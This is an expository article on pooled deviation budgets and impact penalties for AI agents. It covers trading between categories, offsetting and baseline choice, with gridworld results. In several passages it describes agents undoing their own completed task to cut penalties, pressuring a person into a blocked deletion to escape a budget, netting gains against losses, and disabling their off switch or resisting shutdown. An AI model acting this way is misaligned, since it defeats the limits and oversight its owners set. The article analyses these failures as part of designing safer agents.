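# Offsetting and Trading Between Categories in Pooled Deviation Budgets

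## What a pooled deviation budget is and how trades arise in it

A pooled deviation budget is a single limit on everything an AI agent does outside the plan its owner approved. The agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that works through a task in many steps and edits files, spends money or sends messages along the way. Any effect, cost or action that the agent adds to the plan is a *deviation*. The owner assigns each kind of deviation a value in one common unit, and software outside the agent keeps a running total and stops the agent before the total passes the limit.

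A pooled deviation budget combines two ideas that predate today's agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact on its surroundings, since forbidding all impact would leave it unable to do anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) traces the idea of a common unit for different risks to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON proposed "risk tokens" for access to secret documents, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document, in electronic form only, for one day.

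Once different kinds of deviation are measured in the same unit, the agent can trade between them by deviating less in one category and using the saved allowance in another. If the accounts also give credit for repairs, the agent can regain allowance by undoing something it did. Either move can be useful or harmful, and an owner who sets up a pool has allowed at least the trading, knowingly or not.

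### Why an agent gets any allowance

An approved plan rests on guesses about a system that the planner has not yet used. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran agents on 104 tasks on live websites and let them revise the plan once when a step kept failing. The revision substantially raised the share of steps completed and of tasks finished, but the revised plans were less similar to the reference plans taken from experts' annotations. For one model that wrote its plans in a formal planning language, 67.7% of the reference steps had an exact counterpart before the revision and 59.0% after it.

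The evidence from coding agents is more mixed. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of an agent that repairs faults in real software, most of them under some version of the plan "find the fault, reproduce it, patch it, validate the patch". The runs that fixed the fault followed the standard plan more closely, which is evidence for sticking to it, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

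Liu and colleagues also measure work outside the plan. They divide the number of phases in the plan by the number of distinct phases that appear in either the plan or the run. An agent that goes through all four planned phases and then opens an unplanned pull request (a request to merge its code) scores 4/5, or 0.8. They treat the missing 0.2 as a possible distraction, not as a fault in itself. The measure would make a bad budget because it counts kinds of step, not how often each occurs, so fifty unplanned pull requests score the same 0.8 as one.

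Users object when agents depart from the agreed course unannounced, and sometimes when agents are too hesitant to depart from it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 reports of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. Of these reports, 11.5% concerned departures from the agreed course, 1.2% needless requests for permission, and 0.5% sticking to an outdated plan. These shares measure what people choose to post about. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the same categories, the Reddit ranking did not correlate with how many of them had encountered each failure.

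Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that asking the owner about each deviation as it comes up is the cautious choice. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts that ask about a single action, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The company published these figures to argue for its own automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so real owners may well do better than 13.6%. The decline is still a concern if the owner will be consulted fifty times.

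Under this division of labour, a person reviews the plan, an allowance covers modest departures from it, and the agent comes back to the person when the allowance runs out. Parkinson and colleagues propose this arrangement for access rights. Their agent starts with a small baseline of authority, uses a budget to gain more as the task requires, and sends the owner any request that the budget cannot cover.

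### Why the total needs a limit of its own

An automated check on each action can catch a single disastrous command but not the accumulated effect of many actions that are each harmless. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents spent more than their operators intended. If nothing limits the total, a loop that retries a failed step for a few cents each time can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan selected the cases because they were overruns, so they show that the failure recurs across independent projects but not how common it is.

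Money is easy to add up because it comes with a unit. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that irreversible actions add up too, so that a series of tool calls, each minor and authorised, can commit an organisation to something no one decided on. Its remedy, designed for military agents, scores every tool call from 0 to 1 for irreversibility and adds the scores. When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent pauses for human approval.

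*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the problem in a company that tolerates 250,000 dollars of exposure a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. A price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but in all 300 runs the fleet *overdrew*, meaning that its actual exposure exceeded the limit. Exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit with fifty agents and 48 times with a thousand. Refusing any order that would push a shared running total over the limit kept exposure near half the limit at every fleet size.

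The multiples depend heavily on the settings. The limit stayed fixed as the fleet grew, and with only ten agents the individual checks were enough. Whatever the settings, though, checking each order separately cannot catch a total that is over the limit, whether the orders come from one agent over a long afternoon or from fifty agents in the same minute.

### Two rules and an example

A *category* is a kind of deviation that has its own natural unit, such as files changed or dollars overspent. Write $d_i$ for the amount of deviation in category $i$ and $w_i$ for the price of one natural unit. The *charge* is the product $w_i d_i$, the number of budget units that the deviation uses up. With a budget of $B$ units, the pooled rule is

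$$\sum_i w_i d_i \le B.$$

The alternative is a set of *separate caps*, also known as a vector budget, with a limit $c_i$ for each category and no transfer between them:

$$d_i \le c_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

*Headroom* is the unspent part of a budget. In a pool it is $B$ minus the sum of the charges, and any category can use it. Under separate caps each category has its own headroom, $c_i - d_i$, which lapses if that category does not need it. The *exchange rate* between two categories is the ratio of their prices, $w_i / w_j$, so setting the prices determines it even if nobody writes it down.

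Suppose an agent has to move a company's servers to a new provider and has a budget of 100 units for everything the plan left out. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Category | Price | Expected deviation | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned file changes | 1 unit per file | 50 files | 50 |
| Overspend | 1 unit per 100 dollars | 3,000 dollars | 30 |
| Unplanned messages to outside parties | 5 units per message | 4 messages | 20 |
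| Total | | | 100 |

At these prices one message trades for five file changes, or for 500 dollars. An owner who preferred separate caps could set them at the expected amounts of 50 files, 3,000 dollars and 4 messages. The pool permits everything those caps permit, since using all three in full comes to exactly 100, and it also permits combinations that the caps forbid. Measured in charges, the caps enclose a box with a volume of 50 × 30 × 20 = 30,000, and the pool encloses a pyramid with a volume of 100³/6, or about 167,000, so the pool leaves the agent roughly five and a half times as much room. How much harm the extra room allows depends on the worst cases in it, which an average over the whole pyramid does not show.

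Both rules have counterparts in current designs. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for language-model agents, tracks tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars separately, and stops a run as soon as any limited amount reaches zero, even if others remain. Mohammadi allows either a single number, when everything can be measured in money, or a vector, when lost data, downtime and legal exposure do not fit on one scale.

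The weighted sum also appears in research on impact regularisers, which subtract a penalty for side effects from an agent's reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write one family of these penalties as a weighted sum of differences between the actual state and a *baseline*, the state used for comparison. Such a penalty reduces the agent's reward for every unit of deviation but never stops it outright. Under a budget, the agent can deviate without penalty up to the limit, and then it has to stop. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a planner has no built-in reason to conserve its budget. If extra messages would help the migration, an agent with budget left can be expected to send them.

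### Offsetting and trading

*Offsetting* means undoing or counterbalancing an earlier effect so that the measured deviation falls. Suppose the migration agent has changed 60 files, overspent by 3,000 dollars and sent 2 messages. Its total is 60 + 30 + 10 = 100, which leaves no headroom. It then restores 20 of the files to their planned state. If the ledger compares the present state with the plan, only 40 files deviate, the total drops to 80, and the agent has 20 units available again. If the ledger instead adds up actions as they happen, the total stays at 100 at best, and if each restoration counts as another unplanned file change, the agent is not allowed to make the repair at all.

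Offsetting requires a ledger that gives credit. Mohammadi's design gives a refund when the agent cancels an action or successfully compensates for it, although the simulation left refunds out. Sahoo's design has no negative scores, so the sum can only rise until the commander replenishes the budget. An early version of *Concordat* allowed credit by accident. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent's allowance could grow when it handed part of its budget to another agent. The next version fixed this.

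*Cross-category trading* requires only a shared limit, so it can happen even with a counter that never goes down. Suppose the owner expects 50 file changes and 4 messages, but the agent finds a way to do the job with 30 file changes and uses the saving to send 8 messages. The sum is 30 + 30 + 40 = 100, which is within the limit. The agent has undone nothing and received no credit. A separate cap of 4 messages would have blocked the fifth.

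Separate caps do not prevent offsetting, however. If the cap on files counts only those that currently differ from the plan, the agent can restore ten and change ten others. In a pool with credit, the agent can combine offsetting with trading. The agent that restored 20 files can use the 20 units it recovered to send four more messages, which brings its total to 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 with six messages sent. The ledger total is the same as before, although the agent has replaced reversible file changes with messages that cannot be undone.

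A designer may still want either one. An agent that opens a firewall port to copy data ought to close it afterwards, and a ledger that charges for closing the port gives the agent a reason to leave it open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes effects that should be undone from those that should not by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The open port was only a means of copying the data, so closing it is good. Moving the service back to the old servers after the job counts as finished would undo the migration the owner asked for. It would also reduce the deviation if the ledger used the state before the migration as its baseline. The agent in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes the same mistake when it takes a vase off a conveyor belt for a reward and then puts it back.

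As an example of trading, suppose a run involves 55 file changes, 1,000 dollars of overspend and 2 messages. It uses 55 + 10 + 10 = 75 units, a quarter less than the owner was prepared for, but separate caps would block it at the 51st file. The owner could have set that cap higher, but only by guessing in advance which category would need the room. With a pool, the owner judges only the total, and the mix depends on what the agent runs into.

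That advantage follows from the arithmetic, but it has less experimental support than it may appear to have. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging each order by its likely unrecoverable loss let the fleet carry out 1.8 times as much business, by value, as a cap on face value did. Both rules use a pool, so the result supports charging orders accurately but has little bearing on whether to pool categories.

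The prices matter a great deal because the pool compares runs only by their totals. The run with eight messages and the run the owner expected both come to 100 units, so the pool treats them as equal. An owner who would be alarmed by eight messages either has set the price of a message too low or has a worry that no price captures. Parkinson and colleagues keep worries of the second kind out of the budget. They put a ceiling on certain combinations of access, such as private data together with untrusted input and a channel to the outside. The system checks this ceiling before it computes any cost, and a run cannot exceed it, however much of the budget remains.

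## Undoing an effect to return to the baseline

When a ledger gives credit for repairs, which effects an agent has reason to undo depends on the baseline state the designer chose. Most of the evidence on that choice comes from work from 2018 to 2021 on agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Those agents are penalized for deviating instead of being given a budget, but they face the same question of which effects to reverse.

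In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind give the agent this total reward at each time step $t$:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same moment, and $d$ measures the distance between those two states. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily deviation counts against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because some tasks need irreversible steps. A ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot cook from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

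### Three states to compare with

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, $s'_t = s_0$, which is the world as the agent found it. This works well if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, it gives the agent a reason to stop others from changing anything. In the group's simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi would permanently move the world away from its starting state, so the agent can keep its penalty down by taking the dish off the belt.

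Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*. Another name is *clinginess*, since the agent clings to the world as it was. The migration agent would have the same incentive if its ledger compared all files with their state at the start of the run. A colleague's edits would use up the agent's allowance, and the agent could get it back by reverting them.

The *inaction baseline*, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, some policy gets more reward than doing nothing. The paper's side-effect term rewards the agent for keeping possible future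 tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi an average of once per episode, because future tasks involving the sushi become impossible once someone has eaten it. With the inaction baseline, it never interfered. With a neural-network approximation, which would suit larger worlds better, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.05.

Clinginess is harder to remove when people react to what the agent does. If the ledger counts everything people do in response against the agent's budget, the agent has a reason to keep them from responding. If the ledger leaves their responses out, the agent can get around its budget by having a person act for it. For example, a migration agent with no allowance left for deleting a database table could write a persuasive message asking an engineer to delete it. Using a different counterfactual can change whether an effect is attributed to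 the agent or the person, but someone still has to decide which kinds of influence should count against the agent.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as a deviation from that baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that using inaction from the start of the run as the baseline does not help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. The migration agent has a similar problem halfway through copying a database, when stopping may leave both copies unusable.

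Chance makes the comparison harder still. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a person who walks into a room and has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in all other cases. To judge whether it does so, the designer needs the counterfactual for the specific sequence of events that the agent faces, rather than an average over all possible sequences. A simulator can replay the same random events with the agent idle, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

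The *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, requires much less history. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything earlier unchanged. According to Lindner and colleagues, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it to prevent a kind of offsetting that the inaction baseline encourages.

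### The vase on the conveyor belt

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* works through the standard example of harmful offsetting, a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent does so and collects the reward, but in the inaction counterfactual the vase stays on the belt and breaks. From then on, the agent is penalized at every step because the vase is intact in the real world and broken in the baseline. The agent keeps the reward whatever it does next, so it puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the real world matches the baseline, and the penalty stops.

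To illustrate the size of the incentive, suppose the reward is 1 and the intact vase incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each of the ten remaining steps. For simplicity, the vase counts as matching the baseline as soon as it is back on the belt.

| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0 | Whole |
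| Takes it off, puts it back after one step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Broken |

The agent gains nothing by doing what its owner wants, and 0.9 by collecting payment for a rescue and then reversing it.

Changing $\beta$ does not fix this. If the penalty per step is $p$, keeping the vase is worth $1 - 10p$ and putting it back is worth $1 - p$, so putting it back is better by $9p$ for every positive $p$. A smaller $\beta$ only narrows the gap. If $p$ is above 1, the agent does best by leaving the vase on the belt, where it also breaks. The agent would keep the vase if putting it back carried a separate movement penalty of more than $9p$, but that penalty would discourage good repairs as much as bad ones.

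Under a budget, the migration agent would have this incentive only once it had used up its allowance. If the budget measures deviation from a world in which the agent never acted, the finished parts of the job are likely to be the largest deviations, so reversing one of them would free the most allowance for something else.

### Comparing one step at a time

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. Suppose any action that alters what will happen to the vase has a penalty of 0.1. Taking the vase off the belt earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so keeping it there adds no penalty. Putting it back is a new change, and its 0.1 penalty would lower the total to 0.8, so the agent leaves the vase off the belt.

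Because the baseline branches off from the previous step, it also misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the agent lets go, the vase is whole in both the real world and the baseline. By the time it hits the ground, it is also falling in the baseline, since doing nothing at the last step would not have caught it. The vase therefore breaks in both, and the breakage is never counted as a deviation.

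*Inaction rollouts* repair this. After each action the designer runs a model of the world forward twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both runs, and compares the two futures. The vase breaks in one future and not in the other, so the agent pays at the moment it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later time, which is cheap to compute but leaves out anything that happens after that time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a weighted average over all later times:

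$$RV_x(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state by some standard $x$, such as how easily the agent can reach a given situation from it. The state $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the one reached after $k$ idle steps, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later times count for less. An effect that starts $k$ steps from now and then lasts counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vase that will break in two steps counts 81% as much as one that breaks now, and one that will break in twenty steps counts only 12% as much. A designer who worries about slow damage needs a $\gamma$ close to 1 and a model that stays accurate that far ahead.

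Rollouts have their own bias because they assume that the agent takes one action and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues point out that, in the rollout, an agent that jumps cannot prepare to land. Similarly, a migration agent that stops a service to restart it would be penalized for a permanent outage. Lindner and colleagues suggest rolling the agent's own policy forward instead, which would let the forecast include the restart.

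Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli built the stepwise comparison into *attainable utility preservation*, a method that measures deviation by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate it as follows. The designer supplies auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which need not resemble anything people want. For each goal, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could expect to earn on it after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

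$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty on a comparable scale across states, and $\lambda$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent stays idle. Walking through a vase leaves them worth 1 and 12, so the penalty is (9 + 2)/20 = 0.55. Walking around it leaves them worth 10 and 11, so the penalty is 1/20 = 0.05. With a task reward of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the detour earns 0.95 and the direct route earns 0.45. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. It is also a pool itself because it adds up changes across goals, so losing nine points on one goal is penalized as much as losing three points on each of three goals.

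The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chose it for an agent that estimates the effects of its actions before taking them, because with this baseline the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one action or penalized for staying idle.

### The gridworld experiments

To test whether a learning agent would find these incentives, Krakovna and colleagues built each case as a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of estimated values for every action in every state and updating it as it went. The share of random moves fell from 100% to zero over 9,000 episodes and stayed at zero for 1,000 more. In the vase world, an episode lasted 20 steps, and the agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt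 and no penalty for moving.

They combined the three baselines with three ways of measuring deviation:

- *Unreachability* asks how hard it is to get from the present state to the baseline state.
- *Relative reachability* averages, over all possible states, how much harder each one is to reach from the present state than from the baseline.
- *Attainable utility* does the same with the value of a set of goals.

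Two breakable vases, which have four possible arrangements, illustrate the difference between the two reachability measures. Breaking one vase puts two of the four arrangements out of reach, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 1/2. Breaking both gives 3/4. Unreachability gives the maximum of 1 in either case, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the other.

Most of the measures came in several versions. "Discounted" versions treat a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while "undiscounted" ones depend only on whether the agent can get there at all. "Truncated" versions count only losses, while "absolute" ones count changes in both directions. Combining the measures with the baselines gave 24 combinations. For each, the group tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best by the designer's true preferences,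 which the agent could not see. Scores are averaged over 20 repetitions, where 1 is the behaviour the designer wanted and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. All eight combinations with the starting-state baseline did well, as did all eight with the stepwise baseline. Of the eight with the inaction baseline, five offset, two did not, and one did so some of the time. The discounted unreachability and relative reachability penalties scored 0 with the inaction baseline. In those cases the penalty caused all the damage, since an agent without it had no reason to put the vase back.

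The baselines were also tested in three other worlds. In the sushi world, the inaction and stepwise baselines scored close to 1 with every measure, while the starting-state baseline scored 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility. In the third world, a careless agent pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored near 1. The fourth world gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch.

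| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts it back | Corners it | Left alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Keeps it off | Corners it | Left alone |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | Puts it back | Safe | Disabled |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | Puts it back | Safe | Left alone |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | Keeps it off | Safe | Disabled |
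| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | Puts it back | Safe | Left alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted, truncated | Mixed | Safe | Disabled |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | Puts it back | Safe | Left alone |

No measure is shown to pass every test. The two that kept the vase off the belt did so because they do not count reversible changes, such as taking a vase off a belt, so the agent had no penalty to escape. One of them fails the box test, and the other leads the agent to disable its off switch. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed the sushi, vase and box tests, but the group has no off-switch results for them because its method for computing rollouts does not work in that world.

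The experiments show that a learning agent can find the offsetting strategy on its own, and that the choice of baseline is enough to produce or remove it. They do not show how often the situation arises in ordinary work. The worlds have only a few squares, the designer had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent stayed idle, and the tuning of $\beta$ used knowledge that real designers lack. However, that tuning should have favoured the penalties, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the zeros.

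### When the owner wants the effect undone

The stepwise baseline would be close to a solution if all offsetting were bad, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a case in which it leads the agent wrong. The agent has to go to the shop, so it opens the front door of the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, and the agent can prevent that by closing the door behind it.

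Suppose that reaching the shop earns a reward of 1 and breaking a vase carries a penalty of 0.5. When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates what happens if the agent then stands still. The wind blows in and breaks the vase, so the agent receives the 0.5 penalty immediately. With the door open, the vase now breaks by default, so walking on to the shop adds no further penalty and the agent ends with 0.5. If it closes the door first, the vase survives, but the penalty is not refunded and the extra step delays the reward. The agent therefore has no reason to save the vase.

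A baseline of inaction from the start of the run gives the agent the right incentive here. In a world where the agent never left home, the door is shut and the vase is whole. Closing the door prevents a lasting difference from that world, so the agent has an incentive to close it. The same comparison made the agent put the other vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as what an agent does when it "covers up its tracks". The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means, but leave the rescued vase off the belt, because saving it was the objective. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases. The agent has no reason to undo either effect under the stepwise baseline, and has a reason to undo both when the baseline is inaction from the start.

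Whether undoing an effect is harmful also depends on how long ago the effect occurred. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, considers measuring effects against inaction over a limited window, so that the agent has a reason to reverse recent effects but not old ones. It describes some short-term offsetting as desirable and suggests that even the undesirable kind may do little harm over a short period. Reversing an old change can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. If the migration agent renames a database field and restores the old name within a minute, probably nobody will notice. If it restores the name a month later, it may break programs that other teams have since written to use the new name. However, a limited window leaves out effects that appear only after it closes.

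### Letting the task reward protect the result

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes keeping inaction from the start as the baseline, allowing all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects the owner wanted. It argues that a designer should be able to specify the task, even though nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. The agent would earn reward at every step that the task stays done, instead of only once on completion. In the vase example, if each of the ten steps with the vase off the belt earns 1, keeping it off is worth 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9, and putting it back after one step is worth 0.9. In the front door example, the agent still closes the door, because it earns no reward for leaving it open.

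The proposal is plausible but untested. The experiments in the same work measured interference and side effects, but none of their environments gave the agent an incentive to undo its own task.

One of three objections that Lindner and colleagues raise is that a finished task can have side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the result may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects. Suppose the only place to put the vase is the restaurant's doorway, where it blocks customers and adds 0.5 to the penalty at each step. The agent still gets a net reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per step, so it leaves the vase there for all ten steps. If it had received a single reward of 1 instead, the total penalty for leaving the vase there would have exceeded the reward.

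They also point out that many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that answers support requests all day, for example, earns its reward a little at a time. Their remaining objection is that an agent rewarded for every moment after completion loses that reward when someone switches it off, so the proposal gives it a reason to resist. The off-switch results in the gridworlds suggest that such a reason can be enough to make an agent do so.

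They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and that the field needed a new baseline. They suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to reverse anything downstream of the goal state, but it could restore the rest. For the migration, the goal is a service running at the new provider. Customer traffic to the new servers is downstream of that goal, so the agent must not reverse it. The temporary firewall port and the spare copies of the data are not downstream of it, so the agent may clean them up. The graph is difficult to obtain, and the suggestion does not yet cover tasks without a goal state.

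If rewards are rare, a designer can also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. Once the agent has earned its reward for the vase, "doing nothing" means leaving the vase off the belt, and putting it back becomes a deviation. This protects each result as soon as the agent earns the reward for it, but the designer still needs rollouts at each restart to catch effects that have not yet appeared.

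Tying the budget to an approved plan protects the result more directly. The ledger can use the plan's intended end state as its baseline. Moving the service back to the old servers would then increase the deviation, while closing the temporary port would reduce it, and the agent would not need to earn allowance from the finished task. This handles only the consequences that the plan lists. Lindner and colleagues argue that every task beyond the simplest has too many unlisted consequences to write down, although they are often the reason for doing the task. A migration plan may list the move of traffic to the new servers but not the resulting drop to zero in the old provider's usage reports. If the ledger counts the empty reports as a deviation, the agent can regain allowance by sending some of the traffic back.

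### Side effects in language-model agents

It is unknown whether language-model agents would exploit a ledger in this way, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test offsetting in them directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on these agents' side effects has mostly taken the form of evaluation, such as emulating tools to bring out risky actions safely or asking models to recognise a risky sequence of actions. It also mentions software guards that block hard-to-reverse actions. Neither the evaluations nor the guards give the agent a reason to undo an effect.

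Researchers have begun to apply the older kind of penalty to these agents. Overman and Bayati used a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation in a text-based adventure game, and it cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. However, their penalty compares each action with the safest one available at that step, so the agent gains nothing from offsetting.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the nearest large measurement, ran 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one change that the user had not authorised. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the other tasks the rate was 8.4%. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors, so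 the rates may be out of date. Still, the results suggest that agents produce the kind of unplanned effect that an owner might want undone.

The scoring in that benchmark happens to separate the two vase cases. It checks the task against the final state, so an agent that moved a meeting as asked and then moved it back would fail. It counts unauthorised changes from the record of actions, so an agent that added a stray comment to a ticket would get no credit for deleting it, and the deletion would normally count as a second violation. An agent scored this way has no incentive to undo either its task or its side effects. To find out whether language-model agents offset, and which effects they choose to reverse, an experimenter would have to show them a shrinking allowance, let repairs restore some of it, and let them undo both finished work and incidental side effects.

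## How the ledger treats repairs, refunds and gains

Whether an agent gains anything by undoing an effect depends on what the ledger adds up. Let $D_t$ be the charge for all differences from the baseline at step $t$, and let $c_k$ be the charge for the change the agent makes at step $k$. A limit on *present distance* requires $D_t \le B$ at every step. A limit on the *running total* requires $\sum_{k \le t} c_k \le B$. A ledger can also limit $\sum_{k \le t} D_k$, which charges for a deviation at every step it lasts.

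Suppose the migration agent edits a configuration file that the plan doesn't change, so that the old and new servers can exchange data. It makes the edit at step 1, restores the file at step 4, and finishes at step 10. Deviations count against the budget at 1 unit per file.

| What the ledger adds up | Charge if the agent leaves the edit | Charge if it restores the file |
|---|---|---|
| Present distance, at the end of the run | 1 | 0 |
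| Running total, repairs free | 1 | 1 |
| Running total, repairs charged | 1 | 2 |
| Rent over ten steps | 10 | 3 |

Restoring the file saves allowance only under the present-distance and rent rules. The penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* works like rent, so the agent in the conveyor-belt example did better by putting the vase back.

Present distance gives the agent a reason to undo its changes, but it limits only the amount of deviation at any one time. With 100 units, the agent could edit and restore thousands of files as long as no more than 100 differed from the plan at any moment. If each restoration has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of a hundred fails is 63%. Present distance also misses harm that happens before the repair. If the agent opens a firewall port for an hour and then closes it, the final distance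 is zero even if an intruder copied the customer database in the meantime.

A running total does limit this activity. With 100 units, the agent can edit and restore 100 files if repairs don't count against the total, or 50 if they do. But if repairs count, an agent with no allowance left cannot repair its own changes. Two recent designs for agent software differ on the closely related question of whether a repair needs its own permission. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any repair to an outside system as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that permits an action under some condition also permits the agent to undo it if the condition stops holding. Neither design is a budget, but an owner who adopts a running total could borrow the second idea and exempt repairs of recorded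 effects from the limit.

### Subtracting gains from losses

So far the agent has repaired the same thing it changed. It might instead leave the damage alone and improve something else, and then the result depends on how the ledger combines losses and gains. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives a general formula for measures of this kind:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

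Here $V_x$ again scores a state on one source of value, $x$. The difference inside the brackets is positive for a loss relative to the baseline and negative for a gain. The weight $w_x$ sets how much the source counts, and the function $f$ determines how gains are treated.

Suppose an unplanned database change makes old invoices harder for staff to search, a loss of 6 points, and makes the customer website faster, a gain of 6 points. Both weights are 1.

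| Function | Invoice search | Website speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, $f(d) = d$ | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Truncated, $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Absolute, $f(d) = \lvert d \rvert$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The signed function permits *netting*, the subtraction of gains from losses before the total is compared with the limit. An agent that had set the invoice search back by 60 points could cancel that loss with 60 points of improvement anywhere else. A gain without any loss would make the total negative, so the agent could build up credit through easy, unrequested improvements and use it to offset later damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested only the truncated and absolute functions.

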